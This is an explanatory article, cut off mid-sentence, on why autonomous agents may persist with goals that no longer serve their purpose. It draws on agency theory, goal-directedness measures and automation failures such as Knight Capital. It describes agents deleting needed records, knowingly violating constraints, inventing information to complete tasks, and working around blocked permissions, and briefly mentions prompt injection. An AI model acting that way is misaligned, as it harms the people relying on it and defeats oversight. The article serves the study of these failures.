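# Why an autonomous software agent may keep pursuing its task against the goals of the system it serves

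## Agents, subsystems and the goals they are given

In computer science, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some result. Programs that tidy a file system, steer a robot or deal with a customer's emails can all be agents. An agent often has a single task within a larger system, such as a company's computer network. The task serves a purpose when someone assigns it, but if circumstances change or turn out differently than expected, the agent may carry on with the task even though it no longer serves that purpose or has begun to work against it. Since the late 1980s, theorists have studied when an agent should give up a goal. The question has become practical as companies hand more of their work to agents that run on large language models.

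### What makes a program an agent

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined it as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser objected that this includes every program, since any input can be called "sensing" and any output "acting". They defined an autonomous agent more narrowly, as "a system situated within and a part of an environment" that "senses that environment and acts on it, over time" and does so "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

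Each clause of the definition excludes some systems. An agent is situated in an environment, so the same machine can be an agent in one place and not in another. A robot with only visual sensors, for example, is not an agent in a room without light. An agent also senses and acts for itself, so nobody else has to feed it input or interpret its output. "Over time" rules out a payroll program, which runs once and then waits until someone calls it again, whereas a software agent "typically runs until it decides not to". The payroll program also fails the requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later, because the payslips it prints do not normally change what it reads next.

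A goal is part of an agent's "own agenda" if it steers the agent's choice of actions, wherever the goal came from. Franklin and Graesser expressly include goals that a designer builds in. Their limiting case is an agent whose only drive is to do what a man called George tells it. Consulting George and following his instructions both serve that drive, so the agent still acts on its own agenda. Franklin and Graesser add that an agent with its own agenda will respond to changes that bear on its concerns and ignore other changes.

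The simplest system that meets the definition is a thermostat. It has one or two senses, a single action and a very simple control mechanism. It qualifies because it reads the temperature, switches the heating, and then reads a temperature that the heating has altered. Franklin and Graesser accepted this odd result as a risk of offering any definition. Others have proposed stricter criteria. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires planning over several steps and a record of the surroundings that lasts between interactions, which excludes purely reactive systems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent, because it only compares the current temperature with a setpoint and does not appraise what is significant.

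The wider definition is still useful here because the thermostat shows the problem in its simplest form. It will keep a house warm for a month while the owners are abroad, since temperature is the only thing it measures. Unlike the thermostat, a more capable agent can choose among many ways to reach its result, and some of them may damage things that its goal leaves out.

### Subsystems and language-model agents

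A subsystem is part of a larger system and carries out its own task without step-by-step direction. Franklin and Graesser describe an early example, Sumpy, which maintained a Unix file system. Sumpy consisted of four smaller agents. One wandered through the file system, one compressed files, one backed them up, and one put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each had its own simple agenda and its own access to the commands for inspecting and changing the system, and they hardly communicated with each other. The compressing agent could work without information about why the disk needed space.

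An agent usually takes direction from a person, but it can also take direction from another program, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. For example, if a person asks a chatbot a question and the chatbot passes part of it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is both the person's agent and the medical agent's user.

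In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. The model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, a file store or an email account. *Sapien* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a control program called the harness gives the model the user's task and a record of the actions so far. The model replies with the next tool call, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer, or decides that the task is complete. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the record and the cycle repeats. The US standards agency NIST notes in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that larger versions contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

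*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes another way the cycle can pause. In its example, an agent filing travel receipts finds that the expense system has flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Much depends on whether an agent stops to ask and on what it asks about.

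### The task goal and what it stands for

Suppose a company whose disks are filling up installs a storage agent and tells it to bring disk use under a limit. The agent can list files, see their size and age, and compress, move or delete them. The company also needs to keep its records, because auditors, courts and customers may ask for them years later.

The task goal is the result the company has told the subsystem to bring about, which here is disk use under the limit. The overall objective is what the company wants on the whole, including things the task does not mention. Here it includes enough disk space for the business to run and records that someone can still find. Most of the time the two agree, because the agent can reduce disk use by deleting temporary files and duplicates that nobody misses. The two conflict when only the records are left to delete. From then on the agent has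 a lapsed goal, one that no longer serves the overall objective although the agent may still be able to achieve it.

A constraint is a rule that the agent should respect while pursuing its task goal, for example "delete nothing from the accounts folder". The company could have protected its records this way, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand and known where all the records were. Many constraints stay unwritten because they seem too obvious to state. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups together failures in which an agent satisfies the letter of a request but violates constraints that its user left implicit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example very close to the storage agent, in which an agent deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

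An agent may violate a constraint even when it is written down. The survey of safety benchmarks cites tests by Li and colleagues in which language-model agents recognised that they were violating a constraint and proceeded anyway.

### The argument in five steps

The reason to expect a subsystem to run on past the point of usefulness can be set out as follows.

1. A subsystem receives a task goal that stands in for a larger objective.
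2. It chooses its actions by that goal.
3. It drops the goal only under its commitment rule, the rule that fixes the conditions under which an agent drops a goal.
4. The larger objective does not appear in that rule, or else a check against the objective costs more than it is worth by the subsystem's own measure.
5. So when the goal and the objective part, the subsystem continues with the goal.

In the storage case, the company wants a working computer system, but the agent's instruction is to keep disk use under a limit. The agent prefers whichever deletion frees the most space. Suppose its commitment rule (theorists distinguish several) lets it drop the goal once disk use is under the limit or there is nothing left that it can delete. When only records remain and the disks are still too full, neither condition is met, because the agent can delete records like any other files. It could check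 whether anyone needs a file before deleting it, but each check takes time and frees no space. So it deletes the records without weighing their value, because its procedure does not include that step.

If the first four statements are true of an agent, the fifth follows. Any real disagreement is therefore about how often they are true.

The argument does not depend on malice, self-awareness or a wish to survive. "Chooses" and "pursues" describe what a program does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly note that a robot can cross a room without humanlike beliefs about it. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, also uses words such as "believed" and "refused" only for observable behaviour and for what the agents report about themselves.

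### Where the steps can fail

A task goal may cover everything the user wants. If someone asks a program to sort a list and wants only a sorted list, the program's goal cannot conflict with the user's. Such complete goals are easier to set for small tasks than for large ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

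An agent may also steadily pursue a goal other than the one its trainers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was in the same place throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether language models pursue any goal consistently enough for the argument to apply. It divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. Across all the tasks and leading models studied, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The paper therefore predicts that capable systems will cause accidents more often through unpredictable behaviour than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

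This is good evidence against assuming that every failed agent was single-minded. It is weaker evidence about the storage agent, which could do harm with only a short run of consistent deletions. The finding also concerns the proportion of error that is erratic, and some failures can be consistent even when most are not. *The Hot Mess of AI* itself concludes that research on badly chosen goals, or goal misspecification, becomes relatively more important.

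An agent can also stop pursuing a goal for reasons outside the commitment rule, such as when the program crashes, its budget runs out, or a person switches it off. Franklin and Graesser remarked that a human can pull the plug on an agent, "but not always". They had in mind agents that move from machine to machine across the internet.

Engineers have the most control over the fourth step, because they can write the larger objective into the rule or make checking easier. There is some evidence that agents can learn to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Its common reasons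 for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). These reasons mostly concern how to do the task, and none is a doubt about whether the task still serves its purpose.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could send email, run commands and manage files on their own, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

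Finally, the agent's goal may never diverge from the system's objective while the agent is running. A short task in a stable setting can end before anything relevant changes, and in that case even an agent with a poor commitment rule will do no harm.

### Two other faults

An agent that keeps pursuing a lapsed goal differs from one that is too weak to do its task. A weak storage agent misreads file sizes, calls the wrong command, or gives up with the disks still full. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure in its analysis of more than 3,600 failed runs, which a language model sorted into categories. The categories for faulty tool calls and bad reasoning are separate from "alignment", which covers pursuing the wrong objective and inventing information to complete the task. The distinction matters because greater skill fixes weakness but may make a lapsed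 goal more harmful, since a more skilful storage agent will find and remove the records sooner.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "misalignment" for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, the paper calls this a mistake. The storage agent's deletion could be a mistake or misalignment. The agent may have no information that the files are records, or it may have read the company's retention policy and deleted them anyway. The five steps can apply in both cases, but better information would help only in the first.

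Misuse by an attacker is also a separate problem. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language-model agent will read, such as an email ordering it to forward the user's last ten messages. A storage agent might read a planted file that orders it to delete the accounts folder. The company would lose the same records, but the harmful goal would come from an outsider. NIST likewise lists attacks and deliberately placed backdoors separately from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. A filter on incoming text may catch the attacker's order, but it isn't meant to catch the company's own instruction to bring disk use under the limit.

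## How pursuing a goal differs from following a script

The storage agent deletes the company's records because it picks whichever action frees the most disk space. A script is a program that carries out fixed steps whether or not they still lead to the intended result, so it could delete the same records without choosing between actions. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart until something gets in the way and they act differently.

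The American psychologist William James described this difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever instead of moving round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds a way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and he can change his path indefinitely to reach it.

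James also discussed an experiment on headless frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on such a frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. A simple trigger mechanism would only have moved the stump, which sometimes happened too. James treated the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind. Whether software has a mind can stay open here, because the experiment tests only behaviour. The experimenter takes away the usual means and watches whether the same result still occurs.

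### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave a mechanical account of purpose. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Under the paper's definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because although its designer had a purpose, its hands do not move towards any particular final state.

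Unlike the clock, the torpedo uses negative feedback. It detects the gap between its course and its target and steers to reduce it, so if the target turns, the torpedo turns too. This correction can fail if the machine overshoots each time, because it may swing more and more widely and miss. Correction can also stop too early. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement, so it cannot adjust if the frog jumps after the strike has begun.

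The gap measures only the torpedo's distance from its target. If the war ended while the torpedo was running, that would change neither the distance nor the torpedo's course.

### The blocked-route test

James's examples and the feedback account together suggest a test, which is to block the route a system usually takes to its result and see whether it repeats the same step, halts, or reaches the result another way. Reaching it another way is evidence that the system chooses its steps for the result they produce.

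Suppose the company had installed a script instead of the storage agent. At two every morning, the script deletes all files over thirty days old from the "temp" folder. An administrator then moves the temporary files to another folder. That night the script checks the old folder, finds nothing to delete and ends, and the disks keep filling up. If its programmer included a retry, the script repeats the step as many times as the code specifies. Before the move, the script would have deleted old files even when the disks were nearly empty, because none of its steps measures disk use.

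A thermostat can overcome some obstacles. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer, and the room may still reach the set temperature. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps its switch closed and the room stays cold, much as the filings stay pressed against the card. The thermostat has feedback but only one way to change the temperature.

A language-model agent can try many ways to reach its goal. If the storage agent's delete command fails, the agent can compress the files, move them to another disk, write a small program that deletes them, or change the permission that blocked the command. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, call this goal persistence, meaning that the system changes its strategy when an approach fails but keeps its core goal. They treat it as separate from intelligence, since a system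 can be good at solving problems without being inclined to keep trying.

Language models respond inconsistently to obstacles. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how 13 openly available models reacted when a tool call failed. The right reaction depends on the fault. A model should repeat the request after a temporary server error, correct the request if a field is empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. When a temporary error arrived in the usual form, as a message from the tool, five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the request in at most 37% of cases. Moving the same error text and guidance to a different place in the conversation could change what a model did next.

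These results complicate the test. An agent that repeats a step may not be following a script, because an agent pursuing a goal should also retry after a temporary fault. Blocking a single step also gives little evidence about a language model, so a tester needs to use several kinds of obstacle and present them in more than one way.

An agent may also stop because it was instructed to. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests agents with a prompt stating that sub-tasks may be achievable "through different tool combinations" and instructing the agent to stop and report the failure if no available approach works. An agent that halts under this prompt may have searched thoroughly for alternatives first.

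A program can also pass the test without a language model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores its tools as a network of possible routes, each with a weight. When a tool fails, the system sets the weight of every route through it to infinity and uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight, to select another. It consults a language model only when no path to the goal remains. The program can vary its means, but only among routes already in its network. Scripts and agents therefore differ in degree, depending on how many routes a system can find and whether anyone listed them beforehand.

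### A causal definition of agents

The blocked-route test involves changing one thing about the world and seeing whether the system responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a general definition on the same idea. It proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

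Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- if it chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it chooses left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

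So the mouse should choose right. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should choose left. They also swap if the probability stays the same but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that switches sides when it learns of either change is an agent by this definition. If a mouse keeps choosing right out of fixed habit, it gets the cheese 30% of the time after either change.

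The mouse must have some way to learn of the change, such as repeated trials. Otherwise even a perfect agent would carry on as before. A system that fails to adapt may lack a goal or may lack information about the change, so the experimenter has to rule out missing information before concluding anything about goals.

The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, changes in the ice should stop affecting its choices. That would show that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. An engineer could test the storage agent similarly by making deletions stop lowering the disk-use figure. If the agent then stops deleting, it was deleting only to lower that figure.

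A thermostat on its own is not an agent by this definition, although it is one by Franklin and Graesser's. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished policy usually does not, because nothing updates it after training.

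A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its training has normally ended before anyone uses it, but it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. If the result shows that the "delete" command now only moves files to another folder, the agent can look for a different command. We can call this a changed policy or a single fixed policy that covers many situations. Either way, unlike the nightly script, the agent responds to a change in what its actions do.

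### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score is how much better treating the system as a noisy maximiser of some goal predicts its behaviour than assuming it chooses at random.

To calculate it, an observer names a goal and gives each outcome a value. For a single choice, the noisy maximiser takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's expected value and β sets how reliably it picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β rises it comes closer to always taking the best action. The observer uses whichever β fits the behaviour best, so a clumsy system can still score above zero. For a choice among n actions the score is:

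average of log₂ p − log₂(1/n)

Here p is the probability that the fitted maximiser assigns to the action the system took. "Maximum entropy" in the name means that the noisy maximiser is the most random of all behaviours with a given level of success, so using it requires no assumptions about the system except how well it does.

Suppose four actions are equally available and one reaches the goal. If a system always takes that action, the best-fitting maximiser gives it a probability of 1, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, the highest possible for one choice among four. If the system chooses at random, the best fit is β = 0, each action has a probability of 1/4, and the score is 0. If it takes the goal action half the time and spreads its other choices evenly, it scores about 0.21 bits. If it takes the goal action four times out of five, with the rest still spread evenly, it scores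 about 0.96 bits.

A script can also score 2 bits. Suppose there are four folders, the disposable files are always in "temp", and the script always empties "temp". The fitted maximiser predicts this perfectly. Now suppose the disposable files are in a random one of the four folders each night, and any program can look up which. An agent that checks and empties the right folder still scores 2 bits. The script still empties "temp", which is right on a quarter of nights, the same as choosing at random, so its score falls to 0 even though its behaviour has not changed.

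MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes a system under the conditions in which it was observed, and that it can change when those conditions do. They suggest that deliberate interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from spurious ones. In the previous section, for example, the agent's behaviour fitted the goal of collecting the coin until the researchers moved the coin and the agent ran to its old location.

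A low score also doesn't prove that a system has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed the measure for optimal behaviour in a small grid world with a cliff. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of behaving would reach the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move to a goal square in grids with walls. They reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. The model did about as well on the altered grids as on the originals, although a memorised list of moves would have failed. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched a key in every trial.

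When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The goal in the instructions predicted most of the model's behaviour in this simple setting, but predicting the rest also required knowing about its tendency to move towards keys.

### Are goals only a way of describing behaviour?

Some philosophers doubt that a goal is something inside a machine that a test could find. The best-known source of this doubt is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. One can use physics, or one can assume that the system will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. The third way, the "intentional stance", is to work out what a rational agent in the system's position would believe and want, and predict that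 the system will act accordingly. This works for people and chess computers. It even works a little for lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to the ground. If lightning can have a goal in this sense, saying that the storage agent has one may tell us little about the agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, apply the doubt to AI and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, since each would explain the same run. The storage agent's goal is unclear in the same way, because in an ordinary week "keep disk use under the limit" and "keep the company's computers working" would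 lead to the same deletions. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, noting that if the observer counts a system's own actions as the outcome, every system that behaves predictably, including a script, gets the highest score.

Even so, some descriptions predict better than others. In Dennett's example, one could say that his lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but adds nothing to what everyone already knew. Dennett held that anyone is free to take the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagined someone overhearing a telephone call in which a husband says he is bringing his boss home to dinner and his wife asks him to buy wine. The listener can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The prediction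 doesn't depend on which streets the car takes or where it has to brake.

Describing a system by its goals is useful in the same way because it predicts which obstacles will stop the system, and anyone can check those predictions without settling what a goal really is. If the nightly script is only following its steps, moving the temporary files will protect them, but buying a larger disk will not stop the script from deleting whatever is in the old folder. If the storage agent is pursuing low disk use, moving the files will only delay it, but a larger disk will stop it by bringing disk use under the limit.

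Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains when it is useful to describe behavior in terms of goals. An animal may seek food in many different ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and nothing else. They have in common that the animal is seeking food. A thermostat always works by the same mechanism, so once that mechanism has been explained, describing the thermostat as having a goal adds little.

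The ambiguity that Rajcic and Søgaard point out also shrinks when the situation changes. The two descriptions of the storage agent predict the same behavior only while there are files that nobody needs. Once only the records are left, we would expect the agent to delete them if its goal is to keep disk use under the limit, but not if its goal is to keep the company's computers working. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, and accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

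### What changes for safety

A reviewer can read the nightly script and list everything it can do to the disks. The script may still do those things at the wrong time or to the wrong files, and a program that follows its steps can do enormous damage, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. But its failures come from steps that somebody wrote, so the reviewer can check, line by line, what will happen if the assumptions are false.

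The storage agent's instruction can't be reviewed this way, because it names a result and leaves the steps open. To find out what the agent might do, a reviewer has to consider everything its tools and permissions allow, including combinations that nobody has thought of. Companies use agents because this freedom lets an agent finish a job when a tool breaks or a folder moves. But *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when a step fails, language-model agents sometimes complete the task by a new route that lacks a protection the old one had.

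Safeguards can fail for the same reason. If the storage agent ranks its actions only by how much space they free, it has as much reason to work around a refused permission as a broken disk. An engineer can expect a script not to look for a way around a blocked step, but an agent can look for other routes to its goal. A block therefore protects the records only if it covers every route the agent can find, or if the agent treats it as a constraint.

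## Automated programs that ran on against their purpose

An agent can do harm by finding its own way to a result, but a program that only follows fixed rules can also run on past its purpose if it keeps repeating a step and has no working check to stop it. This happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, in a large sale of stock index futures in 2010, and at Amazon's cloud computing business in 2025. Investigators or the companies themselves have described in detail what the rules failed to check in each case.

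### Knight Capital: a check cut off

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs made trades that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

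The program was an order router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed it customers' "parent" orders, and it sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. If a parent order is for 1,000 shares and each child order is for 100, the router should stop after ten child orders have traded, but it can only do so if something counts the shares. An old routine in SMARS, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop once it had filled the parent order.

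Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer received the count.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start only the new code. But a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

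When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, totaling more than 397 million shares, from 212 parent orders placed by customers. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per parent order and about 1,500 trades a second.

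Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Other safeguards could have caught the error, but none could stop the router. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares then built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block any orders. Knight's final positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. One trading group at Knight had strategies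 that shut down automatically when they breached a profit-and-loss limit, but SMARS had no such cut-off.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses grew faster. Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

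### The E-Mini sale: a check nobody specified

Power Peg no longer had the check that once determined when it should stop. The program that sold futures on 6 May 2010 ran as its user had configured it, but it had no instructions about price.

The seller, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. It set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If the market fell, the company's profit on the contracts would offset part of the loss on its shares.

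The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the day's events. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's description of the program, which was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time".

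Under this rule, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500. The rule was meant to stop a large order from swamping a quiet market. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, described the orders as small and adapted to the market's liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders rush to sell, and then the rule makes the program sell faster in a falling market.

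The program started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, after bad economic news from Europe had unsettled investors. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price was falling fast. The remaining buy orders in the E-Mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Share prices fell too, and the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

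At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-Mini was almost back to its level before the drop. The program kept selling after the pause. According to CME Group, the whole order took about twenty minutes, so the program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about seven minutes, roughly doubling its pace from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 5,700. It stopped because it had sold every contract in the order.

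### How far did the sale cause the crash?

The joint report attributed the crash to the size and manner of the sale in an already nervous market with few buyers. CME Group disputed this the next day. It calculated that the seller accounted for 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The seller made more than half of its sales while the market was rising. The exchange had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but these figures count against the idea that one seller forced the price down alone. The program's share may have dropped below 9% because a target based on the previous minute's volume lags when volume is surging.

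Even a small share of sales can matter if few traders are willing to hold what others sell. Kirilenko and colleagues studied trading records for every account in the E-Mini market. They found that the combined net holdings of traders who normally buy and resell within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program was selling more than twelve times that number. High-frequency traders, the fastest of this group, traded in the same pattern during the crash as before it. This supports the joint report's account, but not independently, because the report drew partly on an early version of the same paper.

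Accounts also differ on how the program placed its orders. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data firm Nanex argued that the seller never used orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, the program only offered contracts and waited, which makes it harder to blame for pushing prices down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, finance researchers who had the seller's own trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

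Normally, when E-Minis become cheap compared with a fund that tracks the same index, traders buy the E-Minis and sell the fund. This connects a large seller in one market with buyers in others. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present what they call "suggestive evidence" that this connection broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in its own market.

US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders that he intended to cancel before they could trade. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). His plea did not establish how much his orders moved the market. Before the plea, Aldrich and colleagues had examined the E-Mini order book at millisecond resolution. They found little or no relation between sell orders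 far from the current price, as his were, and later price movements. They judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data.

Aldrich and colleagues caution that nobody can rerun the day or inspect all the trading programs that were active. They also found that reports of some trades in the index-tracking fund were increasingly delayed as the crash began, but could not tell whether this was a cause or a symptom. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

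The program's instructions are much less disputed than its effect on the market. They would have kept it selling even if someone else had started the crash. Yueshen estimates that the prices it accepted cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. At the widest gap, E-Minis were more than 1% cheaper than the fund tracking the same index, so a program that compared the two prices could have used the difference as a signal to pause. This is a weaker example than Knight's of a program running on against its purpose, because the company did want to sell 75,000 contracts and got its protection against further falls, though at a much worse price than necessary.

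### The Amazon outage: a check made too early

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to programs that keep the service's network addresses up to date.

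Other programs find DynamoDB by its name, which the domain name system (DNS) converts into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. The set of machines changes constantly as AWS adds capacity or equipment fails, so a program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic among them. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in different locations so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

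Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then goes through a list of endpoints, the names under which customers reach the service, and updates each in turn. If another Enactor is already updating an endpoint, it retries until it succeeds. The work usually takes so little time that the first check is still correct at the end. On 19 October it was not:

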